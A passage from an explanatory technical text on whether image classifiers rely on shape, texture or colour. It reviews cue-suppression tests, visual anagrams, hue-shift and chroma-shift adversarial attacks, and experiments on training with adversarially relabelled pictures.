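| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

All 12 networks in the study lost the most accuracy without local shape, and 11 of them lost the least without colour. The standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy without texture and 92.4% without colour, although it had seemed heavily dependent on texture in the cue-conflict test.

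These results don't fully contradict the earlier ones, because the two studies define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of one bottle, or of its neck, as shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks would appear to follow texture in the cue-conflict test and local shape in the suppression test. Both sets of results are consistent with a standard ResNet-50 that relies mostly on small parts of an object and makes limited use of their overall arrangement.

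### How much colour matters

A loss of 7.6% of accuracy is small, but testing with 16 classes makes colour look less important than it is for ImageNet as a whole. A classifier rarely needs colour to tell a cat from a truck, but it may need it to tell one kind of snake from another. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, tested a ResNet-34 on the standard ImageNet validation photographs, with all 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% in colour to 62.4% in greyscale, so it kept about 84% of its original accuracy.

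The average also hides large differences between classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that converting ImageNet images to greyscale reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy by 67% for prepared dishes, 60% for fruits and 43% for vegetables, but by only 3% for wheeled vehicles and not at all for electronic equipment. Cars come in many colours, but colour helps to distinguish a lemon from other round fruit.

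Greyscale photographs differ from the colour photographs a network was trained on, so some of the lost accuracy may come from that mismatch rather than from losing colour as a cue. But the mismatch alone would not explain why accuracy falls so much more for fruits than for vehicles. People lose less accuracy than networks do. On 16 broad classes, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports an average drop of 4.81% for three networks and 1.88% for people, and the drop for people was not statistically significant.

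The effect of removing colour also depends on the dataset and earlier training. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks on six sets of photographs and tested them in normal colours, in greyscale and with the red, green and blue channels swapped. A network trained from scratch on 200 species of bird lost far more accuracy in greyscale than one trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog. Networks first trained on ImageNet depended less on colour. Four network designs gave similar results on the same data, which suggests that the task matters more than the design.

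Swapping the colours in a picture reduced accuracy more than converting it to greyscale did. If networks ignored colour, wrong colours should have reduced accuracy no more than missing colours. The swapped pictures were somewhat further from the training data than the greyscale ones, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference. Even so, Singh and colleagues concluded that networks often rely heavily on colour.

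Colour can therefore contribute to a decision without being enough on its own. Burgert and colleagues tested this by removing two cues at once from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on each test dataset did best when only shape remained, did worse with only texture, and lost nearly all its accuracy with only colour. In the card-sorting test, by contrast, colour alone was enough.

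The results for individual ImageNet classes also count against a general preference for colour. The standard ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on colour in 94.2% of the 1,000 classes, and more on texture than on colour in 77.6%. In the remaining 22.4%, colour mattered at least as much as texture. The classes with unusually strong reliance on colour included sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots, which have no single typical colour, so the network may have been using the colours of the surroundings or of reflections.

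### Faults in the suppression test

The suppression test does not remove each cue equally. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after each change, using local contrast and fine detail for texture, and the similarity of edges for shape. The unaltered picture scored 1 on both:

| Change | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
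| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled 6 by 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The filter left about half the texture, while shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape. If the filter had removed as large a share of the texture, a standard ResNet-50 would probably have kept less than 79.5% of its accuracy. The figures of 79.5% and 27.6% are therefore not enough to show that local shape matters more. Gaussian blur removes more texture than the filter and gave a similar overall pattern on ordinary photographs, but it also damages shape.

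Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure the effect of these edges, the researchers copied narrow strips from the joins of a shuffled picture onto the original. With a 4 by 4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 80.9% of its accuracy on original pictures with the strips added and 54.8% on fully shuffled ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, the figures were 54.0% and 6.9%. The artificial edges could therefore account for up to half of the loss on the finer grid, though the strips also interrupt some real contours.

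Part of the damage from shuffling may come from unfamiliarity, as the coverage explanation would predict. No ordinary photograph consists of 36 misplaced squares. Modern training often erases rectangles from pictures or pastes in pieces of other pictures, which exposes networks to something similar. This training raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%, but the gain could reflect a broader use of cues or just practice with broken-up pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

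The choice of photographs and the scoring rule also affect the results. For most classes, the researchers chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which are likely to be the easiest. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average share of accuracy kept was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. When the researchers accepted the network's top answer even if its probability was below 0.5, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36.1% of its accuracy without local shape, up from 27.6%, and 94.4% without colour, up from 92.4%, but the order of the cues did not change.

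Even a perfect suppression test would measure how much a network needs a cue, which can differ from how much it uses that cue when all the cues are present. A network might use the yellow of a lemon in every colour photograph and still recognise most lemons in greyscale from their outline and skin. A cue-conflict test shows only which cue determines the classification when cues conflict, so Kihara and colleagues treat the two tests as complementary.

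### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the faults of both tests by showing each cue on its own. They chose ten ImageNet categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. They showed each object's shape as white contours on a black background and its texture as rearranged patches cut from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, a much smaller gap than with the cue-conflict pictures.

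Their score depends on where the correct class comes in the network's ranking of all the classes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

*N* is the number of pictures and *r_i* is the rank of the correct class for picture *i*. If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth on three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. Shape and texture each have a score, and texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two.

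By the new measure, a standard ResNet-50 had no clear preference between shape and texture. Its shape sensitivity was 0.563 and its texture sensitivity was 0.568, so its texture preference was 0.568 / 1.131 = 50%. On the cue-conflict pictures, the same network had a texture preference of 78%.

Adversarial training shows why separate scores are useful. One network, trained against particularly large attacks, had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict pictures, compared with 22% for the standard network. But its shape sensitivity was 0.43, lower than the standard network's 0.56, so the higher shape bias did not mean it had become better at recognising shapes.

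The new scores depend on which classes the researchers chose, because shape and texture come from different classes. An even score might mean that hourglasses were about as easy to recognise as strawberries. When Kim and colleagues used classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, the expected effects of different training methods mostly disappeared. They did not measure colour separately.

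They also compared their test with the suppression test on ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Their own test consistently showed a shift towards shape after training meant to encourage it, but the suppression test did not. They attributed this difference to a fault in the suppression test. However, they assumed that such training makes networks rely more on shape, and the evidence from visual anagrams casts doubt on that.

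### Visual anagrams

A visual anagram is a set of picture pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, each pair from 16 square pieces. The same pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. At each step of generation, the program combined the corrections needed for both arrangements, so the pieces suited both animals. All the pictures imitated black paint on a grey background.

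Both pictures in a pair contain the same colours and local textures, so a network can tell them apart only by how the pieces fit together. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network classifies both animals correctly. There are nine animals, so random guessing would get both right in about 1.2% of pairs (1/9 × 1/9).

ResNet-50 scored 16.67% (12 of 72 pairs), and a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures scored 23.61%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on captioned pictures, scored 77.78%, though the two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The best networks came close to human performance. High accuracy on photographs therefore does not require sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together, but some training methods produce that sensitivity.

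Networks limited to small patches could use any new local details where the pieces meet, yet they scored only between 1.4% and 5.5%. This suggests that recognising such details is not enough to pass. A further experiment restricted attention in DINOv2, the family of networks trained on curated pictures without labels, so that each patch could draw only on its close neighbours. This restriction sharply reduced the score when applied in the middle layers. Blocking the close neighbours and leaving the distant ones available had little effect.

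Shape bias predicted this ability only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.64 with the configural score across the 86 networks. Adversarial training and training on stylised pictures raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed the configural score. Kim and colleagues, however, found higher shape sensitivity after training on stylised pictures together with the originals. Both findings could be right, because a network might identify a contour drawing from one distinctive part, which is not enough to solve an anagram.

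The anagrams help to explain why the standard ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy when the suppression test rearranged large pieces of each photograph. The network could recognise many objects without using the whole arrangement. But the anagrams are generated paintings of nine animals, and a low score may partly reflect their unusual style. They also don't test how a network uses colour in photographs, since colour never distinguishes the two animals in a pair.

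### Medical and aerial images

Burgert and colleagues found a different order of cues for images other than photographs of everyday objects. They used ResNet-50 on five datasets of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. The datasets had different numbers of classes, so the researchers rescaled accuracy, with guessing as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1. With ten equally common classes, a network whose accuracy fell from 90% to 50% would score (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

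On ordinary photographs, shuffling pieces of the image reduced accuracy the most, while filtering out texture or removing colour had little effect. Medical networks depended more on colour. Converting images to greyscale greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, including images of blood cells, tissue and skin. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which had no colour to remove. Filtering out texture moderately reduced accuracy on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of the retina or skin.

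Networks for aerial and satellite images relied most on texture. Farmland and housing often appear from above as repeated patterns without a distinctive outline, so texture is a sensible cue for classifying them. Removing colour also notably reduced performance, probably because colour helps to distinguish types of land.

Differences in training could have caused some of this contrast, since the networks for ordinary photographs had first trained on ImageNet and the others had not. Without that earlier training, networks for ordinary photographs were more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture. When the medical and aerial networks also trained first on ImageNet, the aerial networks relied somewhat less on colour and texture, but the broad differences between the domains remained.

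Colour can be a valid cue in medical images, where the colour of a stained cell may help identify it. Relying on colour can still be a shortcut if a different camera or stain changes the colours without changing the diagnosis.

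## Fooling a classifier by changing only the colours

Networks trained on photographs keep most of their accuracy in greyscale, but wrong colours can reduce it more than missing ones. An attacker can also try many sets of wrong colours and keep one that fools the network. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) showed that such a search can make almost any CIFAR-10 picture fool a standard network, although a single random change of hue usually left the network's answer unchanged.

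### Shifting hue and saturation

The attack describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which runs from 0 (red) through 1/3 (green) and 2/3 (blue) back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers and serves as a measure of brightness. The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount *δ_H* and the saturation by the same amount *δ_S*, and leaves the value alone:

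$$H^* = (H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S^* = \mathrm{clip}(S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1), \qquad V^* = V$$

The program then searches at random:

1. It draws a hue shift from anywhere on the colour wheel and a saturation shift between −*i*/1000 and *i*/1000, where *i* is 0 on the first try and rises by 1 each time.
2. It recolours the picture and runs the network on it.
3. It stops if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise it tries again, up to 1,000 times.

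The first try therefore changes only the hue, and large changes in saturation come late in the search. Shifting all pixels by the same amount keeps the picture smooth, whereas changing each pixel at random would look like noise.

A pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50 is red, with a hue of 0 and a saturation of 0.75. A hue shift of 1/3 makes it green, with values of 50, 200 and 50. This changes two of the three values by 150, almost 19 times the usual limit of 8. Lowering the saturation by 0.25 as well gives a paler green, with values of 100, 200 and 100.

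The attack tests more than the network's response to the object's colour, because the shift recolours the background too. A network that relies on green grass to recognise horses could fail even if it ignores the colour of the horse. The shift can also change the perceived brightness, even though it keeps the value constant. The usual greyscale formula weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114, which gives 95 for the red pixel and 138 for the green one. The attack therefore alters some of the light-dark contrasts that mark an object's shape.

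Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three networks: a standard VGG16 (a convolutional network), a VGG16 they had trained on both original and recoloured pictures, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the colour attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
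| VGG16 trained on recoloured pictures | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

### One random shift and the worst of 1,000

The first try, a random shift of hue alone, fooled the standard VGG16 on just over 14% of pictures. A network that classified pictures by colour alone would change its answer much more often. For instance, if three classes had evenly spaced hues, a random shift would bring a picture closer to another class's hue two times out of three.

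The accuracy of 5.7% answers a different question, which is whether any harmful recolouring turned up in 1,000 tries. Suppose that a share *q* of all recolourings of a certain picture fools the network. The chance that at least one of *n* random tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 95%. A picture on which the network withstands 997 of every 1,000 recolourings will therefore almost always count as a failure. (The formula assumes a constant *q*, whereas the real search widens the range of saturation as it goes on.)

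The rate for a single colour shift roughly indicates how a network would cope with unusual paint or lighting that nobody chose to fool it. It also indicates how heavily the network usually depends on colour, and by that measure the dependence is moderate. The rate for the worst of 1,000 shifts matters when an attacker can test many versions of a picture on the network, but it is a poor guide to the network's usual dependence on colour.

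Hosseini and Poovendran also tried to make the classifier put pictures in particular wrong classes and succeeded 35.4% of the time. Each CIFAR-10 picture has nine wrong classes, so recolouring could move an average picture into about three of them. The paper does not report which hues led to which classes. Those results would have tested the clearest prediction of the shortcut explanation, that a recoloured picture moves to the class that usually has its new colour.

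### Hue shifts on more recent networks

In one of their tests of 36 ImageNet networks, Zimmerli and colleagues applied a single random hue shift, again from anywhere on the colour wheel. In a separate test, they multiplied the saturation by a random factor between 0.1, which is nearly grey, and 1.9. The table gives attack success rates for five of the networks, including two versions of SigLIP2, a 2025 system trained on captioned pictures.

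| Network | Weights | Random hue shift | Random change of saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| SigLIP2, base version | 375 million | 14.1% | 3.4% |
| SigLIP2, large version | 1.14 billion | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 23 million | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| DINOv2, largest | 1.14 billion | 2.1% | 0.8% |

The average across all 36 networks was 13.1% for hue and 3.1% for saturation, so giving objects the wrong colours did more harm than fading or intensifying the right ones.

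The attack success rate for ResNet-50 is close to the 14% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, even though the networks and pictures differ. Size alone does not explain the improvement since ResNet-50, because the smallest DINOv2 network has slightly fewer weights and less than half the attack success rate.

These rates don't show how often 1,000 tries would fool the newer networks. For the largest DINOv2 network, the 2.1% might come from a few pictures that it misclassifies after nearly any change of hue, in which case a longer search would fool it on few others. Or every picture might have its own small set of harmful hues, in which case a search would fool the network on almost all of them.

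### What training on recoloured pictures shows

The improvement from 5.7% to 69.1% after training on recoloured pictures is the most useful result for comparing the two explanations. In every pass through the training set, Hosseini and Poovendran used both the original photographs and copies with random hue and saturation shifts, drawn from the full range available to the attack.

Both explanations predict this improvement, because the new pictures filled a gap in the training set and made colour a less reliable guide to the class. But the result does show that this kind of network can classify recoloured objects.

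The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 3.7 percentage points lower than the standard network's. The shortcut explanation would predict such a loss if colour helps to classify ordinary photographs and the network now uses it less. But the standard VGG16 was an existing network that the researchers had downloaded, so other differences in training could also explain the gap.

The attack still succeeded on 23% of the pictures that the retrained network had classified correctly. Training had covered every hue and saturation shift that the attack could use, so a missing range of colours can't be the reason. However, the training shifts were chosen at random, while the attack searched for a harmful one for each picture. Adversarial training, which would use the most harmful colour shift found for each training picture, might reduce the rate further.

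Hosseini and Poovendran warned against taking the improvement as evidence that the network had learned what the objects look like. They cited the experiment by Jo and Bengio, in which training on filtered pictures probably taught a network little more than how to handle the filters. A network trained on recoloured pictures may likewise learn to handle new colours but remain vulnerable to other changes.

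### Do people still recognise the pictures?

A recoloured picture is an adversarial example only if people still recognise the object. Hosseini and Poovendran judged this from sample pictures and did not test it on participants. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a larger human study, but they tested whether a picture looked modified, not whether people recognised the object.

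In the part of the study on the 2018 attack, 74 people each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 recoloured ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). All had passed a test for colour blindness and a check that they understood the task. Real photographs averaged 0.92 and recoloured ones −1.06. The researchers would have treated a difference of up to 0.2 as practically equal, so people clearly noticed the recolouring, though they may still have recognised the objects.

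Other evidence suggests that the objects remain recognisable. People lose almost no accuracy on greyscale photographs, so they rarely need colour to name an everyday object. Fazlija and colleagues also ran four standard networks on the recoloured pictures that had fooled the target network. These networks classified 93% to 96% of them correctly, so the pictures still contained enough information to identify the object. Neither result replaces a test in which people name the recoloured objects, especially for CIFAR-10, where pictures of 32 by 32 pixels have little detail to help people identify an object despite a misleading colour.

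### How well colour attacks transfer

That study attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The 2018 attack, still with 1,000 tries per picture, fooled it on only 14.2% of 2,966 photographs, compared with 90% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The rate was lower partly because Fazlija and colleagues had selected clear pictures of single objects that the ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and the predicted class of such pictures is harder to change. ImageNet photographs also show much more detail than CIFAR-10 pictures.

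Of the recoloured pictures that fooled the target and that people rated, 92.4% fooled none of the four standard networks. Under the shortcut explanation, a picture that fools one network should often fool others that rely on the same link between colour and class. The low transfer suggests that most of the harmful colours exploited something particular to the target. The standard networks may instead have relied less on colour than the adversarially trained target.

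A more elaborate attack, Natural Color Fool (2022), recolours each region of a picture separately, using colours common for that kind of region in a large photograph collection. It fooled the same target on 92.2% of the photographs, so colour changes can succeed far more often than 14.2% of the time. The changes were also more obvious, with an average rating of −1.69. When Fazlija and colleagues showed the pictures that had fooled the target to the standard networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 65.6% correctly and Swin-L, a large transformer, 91.4%.

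### Colour changes that people barely notice

An attack can change only the colours without giving any object a new colour. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) separated each picture into a greyscale version and two colour channels. They left the greyscale version unchanged and shifted the colours slightly, so that a pixel might take its colour from a point half a pixel to the left. Their program used the network's gradient to calculate the most harmful shift for each pixel.

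This attack fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, excluding 1,467 with too little colour to attack. It still fooled the model on 88.8% when it could move colours by at most one pixel in each direction.

People found the changes hard to see. In a test with ten larger photographs, 77 participants judged 77.5% of the pairs of original and altered pictures to be the same, compared with 87.0% of the pairs that were identical.

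A red car remains red under this attack, so the network's errors can't come from associating red with another class. They are more like the errors that other imperceptible perturbations cause, except that this perturbation is in the colour channels. A successful colour attack therefore doesn't by itself show that a network uses colour as a shortcut.

Converting pictures to greyscale before classifying them should block this attack, because the original and altered pictures have the same greyscale version. But in the test by Aydin and colleagues, the conversion lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.7% to 86.3%. The network kept 92% of its accuracy without any colour, which suggests that colour was not its main cue. Greyscale would be a weaker defence against the hue shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran, because those also change the greyscale version.

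### What adversarial training does to colour reliance

Adversarial training did little to protect Mądry and colleagues' network against the colour attack, because it had prepared the network only for small changes.

Adversarial training may even make a network rely more on colour, because colour differences are hard to reverse with small changes to pixel values. Suppose red exceeds green by 60 steps in pictures of one class, while green exceeds red by 60 in another. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8 steps can lower red by 8 and raise green by 8, which still leaves red 44 steps ahead in the first class. Training on attacked pictures therefore discourages the network from using fragile patterns, but not from using this colour difference. The same applies to any cue with a large margin, such as a strong outline or the colour of the background.

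In one test of reliance on colour, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022, *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*) replaced every pixel of a picture with the picture's average colour, which removed all shape and texture. A standard ResNet-18 classified 8.0% of these plain CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, slightly worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Three adversarially trained copies, with increasing limits on the combined size of the changes made to each training picture, scored 16.7%, 15.6% and 17.6%.

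The robust networks had evidently learned something about the usual colour of each class, but this accounts for only a small part of their accuracy. The network that scored 17.6% classified 64.4% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The effect was tiny on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.26% on average colours, and the most strongly trained version scored 0.43%.

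The plain pictures may understate how much networks use colour. A network could recognise a ship partly from blue below and white above, and averaging removes that arrangement. The plain pictures are also unlike anything in the training set, which could affect standard and robust networks differently.

In the other test, Carletti and colleagues covered the edge of each picture with a red, green, blue or white border. People would still recognise the object. On ImageNet, a border 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of the picture, yet it lowered accuracy more than twice as much for adversarially trained networks as for standard ones.

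A border also adds four sharp edges and hides part of the background, so colour may not be the only cause. But the size of the loss varied more with the border's colour in the robust networks than in the standard ones. If only the edges or the hidden pixels mattered, the border's colour should have made less difference.

Carletti and colleagues suggested that adversarial training reduces a network's effective capacity, so it falls back on simple features such as colour. They found that robust networks had more internal signals that nearly duplicated one another, and more that were active across almost the whole picture for every input. Both would limit the variety of features a network can compute.

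Another of their experiments fits the explanation based on margins better. They froze all but the last layer of a robust CIFAR-10 network and retrained that layer on unaltered pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 64.4% to 72.2%, while robust accuracy fell from 33.4% to 20.4%. The network already contained more informative features, but its original last layer had made little use of them, presumably because an attacker could reverse them. If a network already has other useful features, a shortage of capacity can't be the only reason it relies on colour.

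### Masks with new shapes and new colours

As described earlier, retraining ResNet-50 on masked pictures made it more robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks in new colours. Zimmerli and colleagues trained the three copies on different masks:

- One network trained on a single mask pattern in one colour scheme.
- Another trained on the same pattern in two colour schemes.
- A third trained on randomly chosen patterns in the same two colour schemes.

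The retrained networks remained largely robust to masks with new shapes. Masks made of five-sided polygons fooled the original ResNet-50 on 38.7% of pictures, and masks made of twenty-sided polygons fooled it on 46.8%. For all three retrained networks, the rates were below 16%. Rotating the mask by 45 degrees or making it more opaque than in training also reduced their robustness only slightly.

The network trained on one pattern and one colour scheme did well even on the mask that the researchers used to test people, which had the same colour scheme but a different pattern. With this mask at its most opaque, the original ResNet-50 classified 26.2% of pictures correctly, the retrained network 87.2% and people 93.3%. The task had only ten classes, which made it easier for people and networks.

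Masks in either of two new colour schemes fooled the network trained on one scheme more often. Training on two schemes improved its results on both, but all the retrained networks did worse on a third scheme that none of them had trained on. The network with the most varied training did best, outperforming the others by 18% on masks whose pattern and colours were both new.

Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that networks learn to tolerate changes of shape and changes of colour separately. Gaps in the training data explain the poor results on new colours, since each added colour scheme helped. The networks could also have learned a shortcut. The easiest way to ignore a mask is to recognise it by its colours, and a network that did this would cope with any pattern in familiar colours but fail when the colours changed.

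## Do imperceptible perturbations carry real class features?

Imperceptible perturbations barely alter an object's colours, so colour can't explain the errors they cause. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these perturbations contain patterns that help to predict the class in ordinary photographs. If so, a network should be able to learn to recognise cats from perturbations alone, without any correctly labelled picture of a cat.

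### Useful but not robust

A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does under the worst attack within the budget. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all pictures, so that a feature can't look more useful just because its numbers are larger.

For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that an attack subtracts a fixed amount from its usefulness. When the budget limits each pixel value separately, the formula is

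$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_1}{s}$$

Here *a* is the list of weights, ‖*a*‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across all pictures, and *ε* is the budget.

Suppose two features each use 100 pixels to tell cats from dogs. The first is a fine pattern in which each pixel differs from its average by 1 brightness step, in one direction for cats and the opposite direction for dogs. Each pixel also varies at random by about 10 steps, independently of the others. The second is the brightness of a whole patch, which is 20 steps above average for cats and 20 below for dogs. The patch's pixels also vary at random by about 20 steps, but they all vary together. All the weights are +1 or −1, so ‖*a*‖₁ is 100 for both features.

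| | Fine pattern | Patch brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted sum, cats and dogs | +100 and −100 | +2,000 and −2,000 |
| Standard deviation *s* | 141 | 2,828 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Amount lost to an attack with a budget of 8 | 5.66 | 0.28 |
| Robust usefulness | −4.95 | 0.42 |

Each feature alone would classify about 84% of ordinary pictures correctly, so neither has an advantage in ordinary training. Under attack, the patch brightness still indicates the right class on average, while the fine pattern strongly indicates the wrong one.

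Goh looked for such features in CIFAR-10's photographs of trucks and frogs. He split the pictures into their main directions of variation and found none that was both very useful and fragile. The directions with fine detail were less robust and less useful than the others. But he could make a useful non-robust feature by adding up many weak, fragile ones, much as the fine pattern adds up 100 pixels.

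### Training on the wrong labels

The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues had five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. In one version, they chose it at random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every cat got the target "deer".
3. They used a 100-step projected gradient attack to make the network classify the picture as the target.
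4. They relabelled the altered picture with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

The budget limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An attack that spread the full budget evenly over all 3,072 values would change each by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. To a person, the pictures look like the originals with wrong labels.

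Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues had also run it on a version of ImageNet that groups similar classes into nine, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Nine-class ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
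| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random target labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target labels | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The replication closely matched the original result for random labels. For fixed labels, its accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than the original, but still more than three times the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The original networks also scored 55% with random labels and 44% with fixed labels on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result doesn't depend on one set of test photographs.

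The fixed-label version is the harder test because the visible content of each picture is actively misleading. Every training picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible animal would call an ordinary cat "deer" and get almost every test picture wrong. To classify the cat correctly, a network must respond to patterns shared by the perturbations and real cats.

This makes the experiment resemble the card-sorting test, since the visible object and the perturbation both predicted every training label. Ilyas and colleagues tested which one the network followed on ordinary photographs. 43.7% of its answers matched the true class, as expected if it followed the perturbation patterns, and 16.2% matched the class that the visible object had stood for in training. Of the answers that matched either, 73% therefore followed the fragile patterns. This figure may overstate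 the network's preference for them in ordinary training, because an attack had designed the perturbations to be convincing evidence of the target class, and the same patterns are probably fainter in unaltered photographs.

The researchers also made the relabelled pictures with an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. A perturbation of this size rarely changes such a network's answer, so the pictures should contain few useful fragile patterns. A new network trained on the fixed-label version scored only 5.8% on the true labels, and 65.5% of its answers were the label that training had paired with the visible object. The procedure therefore produces high accuracy only when the perturbations exploit an ordinary network's features.

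*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a network trained on altered and relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, with every photograph of a cat removed. The pictures labelled "cat" showed other things, yet the network could still recognise ordinary cats. It failed on frogs because the removed cat photographs were the ones labelled "frog". It tended to call frogs "truck", the label on the altered frog pictures, so it had also learned something from the visible frogs.

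Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-label pictures they had made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. One would expect this if attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

### A training set built from a robust network

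In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50.
2. For each training picture, they recorded the signals that reached the robust network's last layer.
3. They took another training picture at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same signals.
4. They gave the altered picture the label of the picture whose signals it now matched.
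5. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks.

The researchers started from a random picture to remove everything the robust network doesn't use. If the picture is a ship and the label is "cat", any leftover patterns come from the ship. Across the whole set, these leftovers are unrelated to the labels. For comparison, the researchers built a second set the same way from an ordinary network.

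Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment too, but limited the change to each pixel value instead of the combined size. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures, with the budget at the head of each column:

| Training | 2019: no attack | 0.25 combined | 0.5 combined | 2026: no attack | 3/255 per value | 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
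| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on the comparison set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing the training pictures alone raised robust accuracy against small attacks from about 4% to between 42% and 48%. This protection disappeared when attacks could change each value by up to 8/255, while adversarial training still gave 61.6%. Such attacks are much stronger than any in the original experiment, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a combined size of 1.74, more than three times the earlier maximum of 0.5.

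Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to the altered training pictures. Under an attack of size 0.25, a network trained on the robust set classified 77.3% of its training pictures correctly, 62.5% of new pictures made in the same way and 48.3% of ordinary test photographs. Overfitting thus lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and the mismatch between altered and ordinary pictures lowered it by about 14 more.

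Crawford and colleagues offer another reason. They used the network trained on the robust set to build a further set by the same steps. The new pictures looked much like their random starting pictures, as they do when the source is an ordinary network. The network apparently relied on fragile patterns, even though its training pictures came from a robust network. A training set doesn't determine how a network calculates a feature, and a network can build what looks like a robust feature, such as an outline, from many fragile details.

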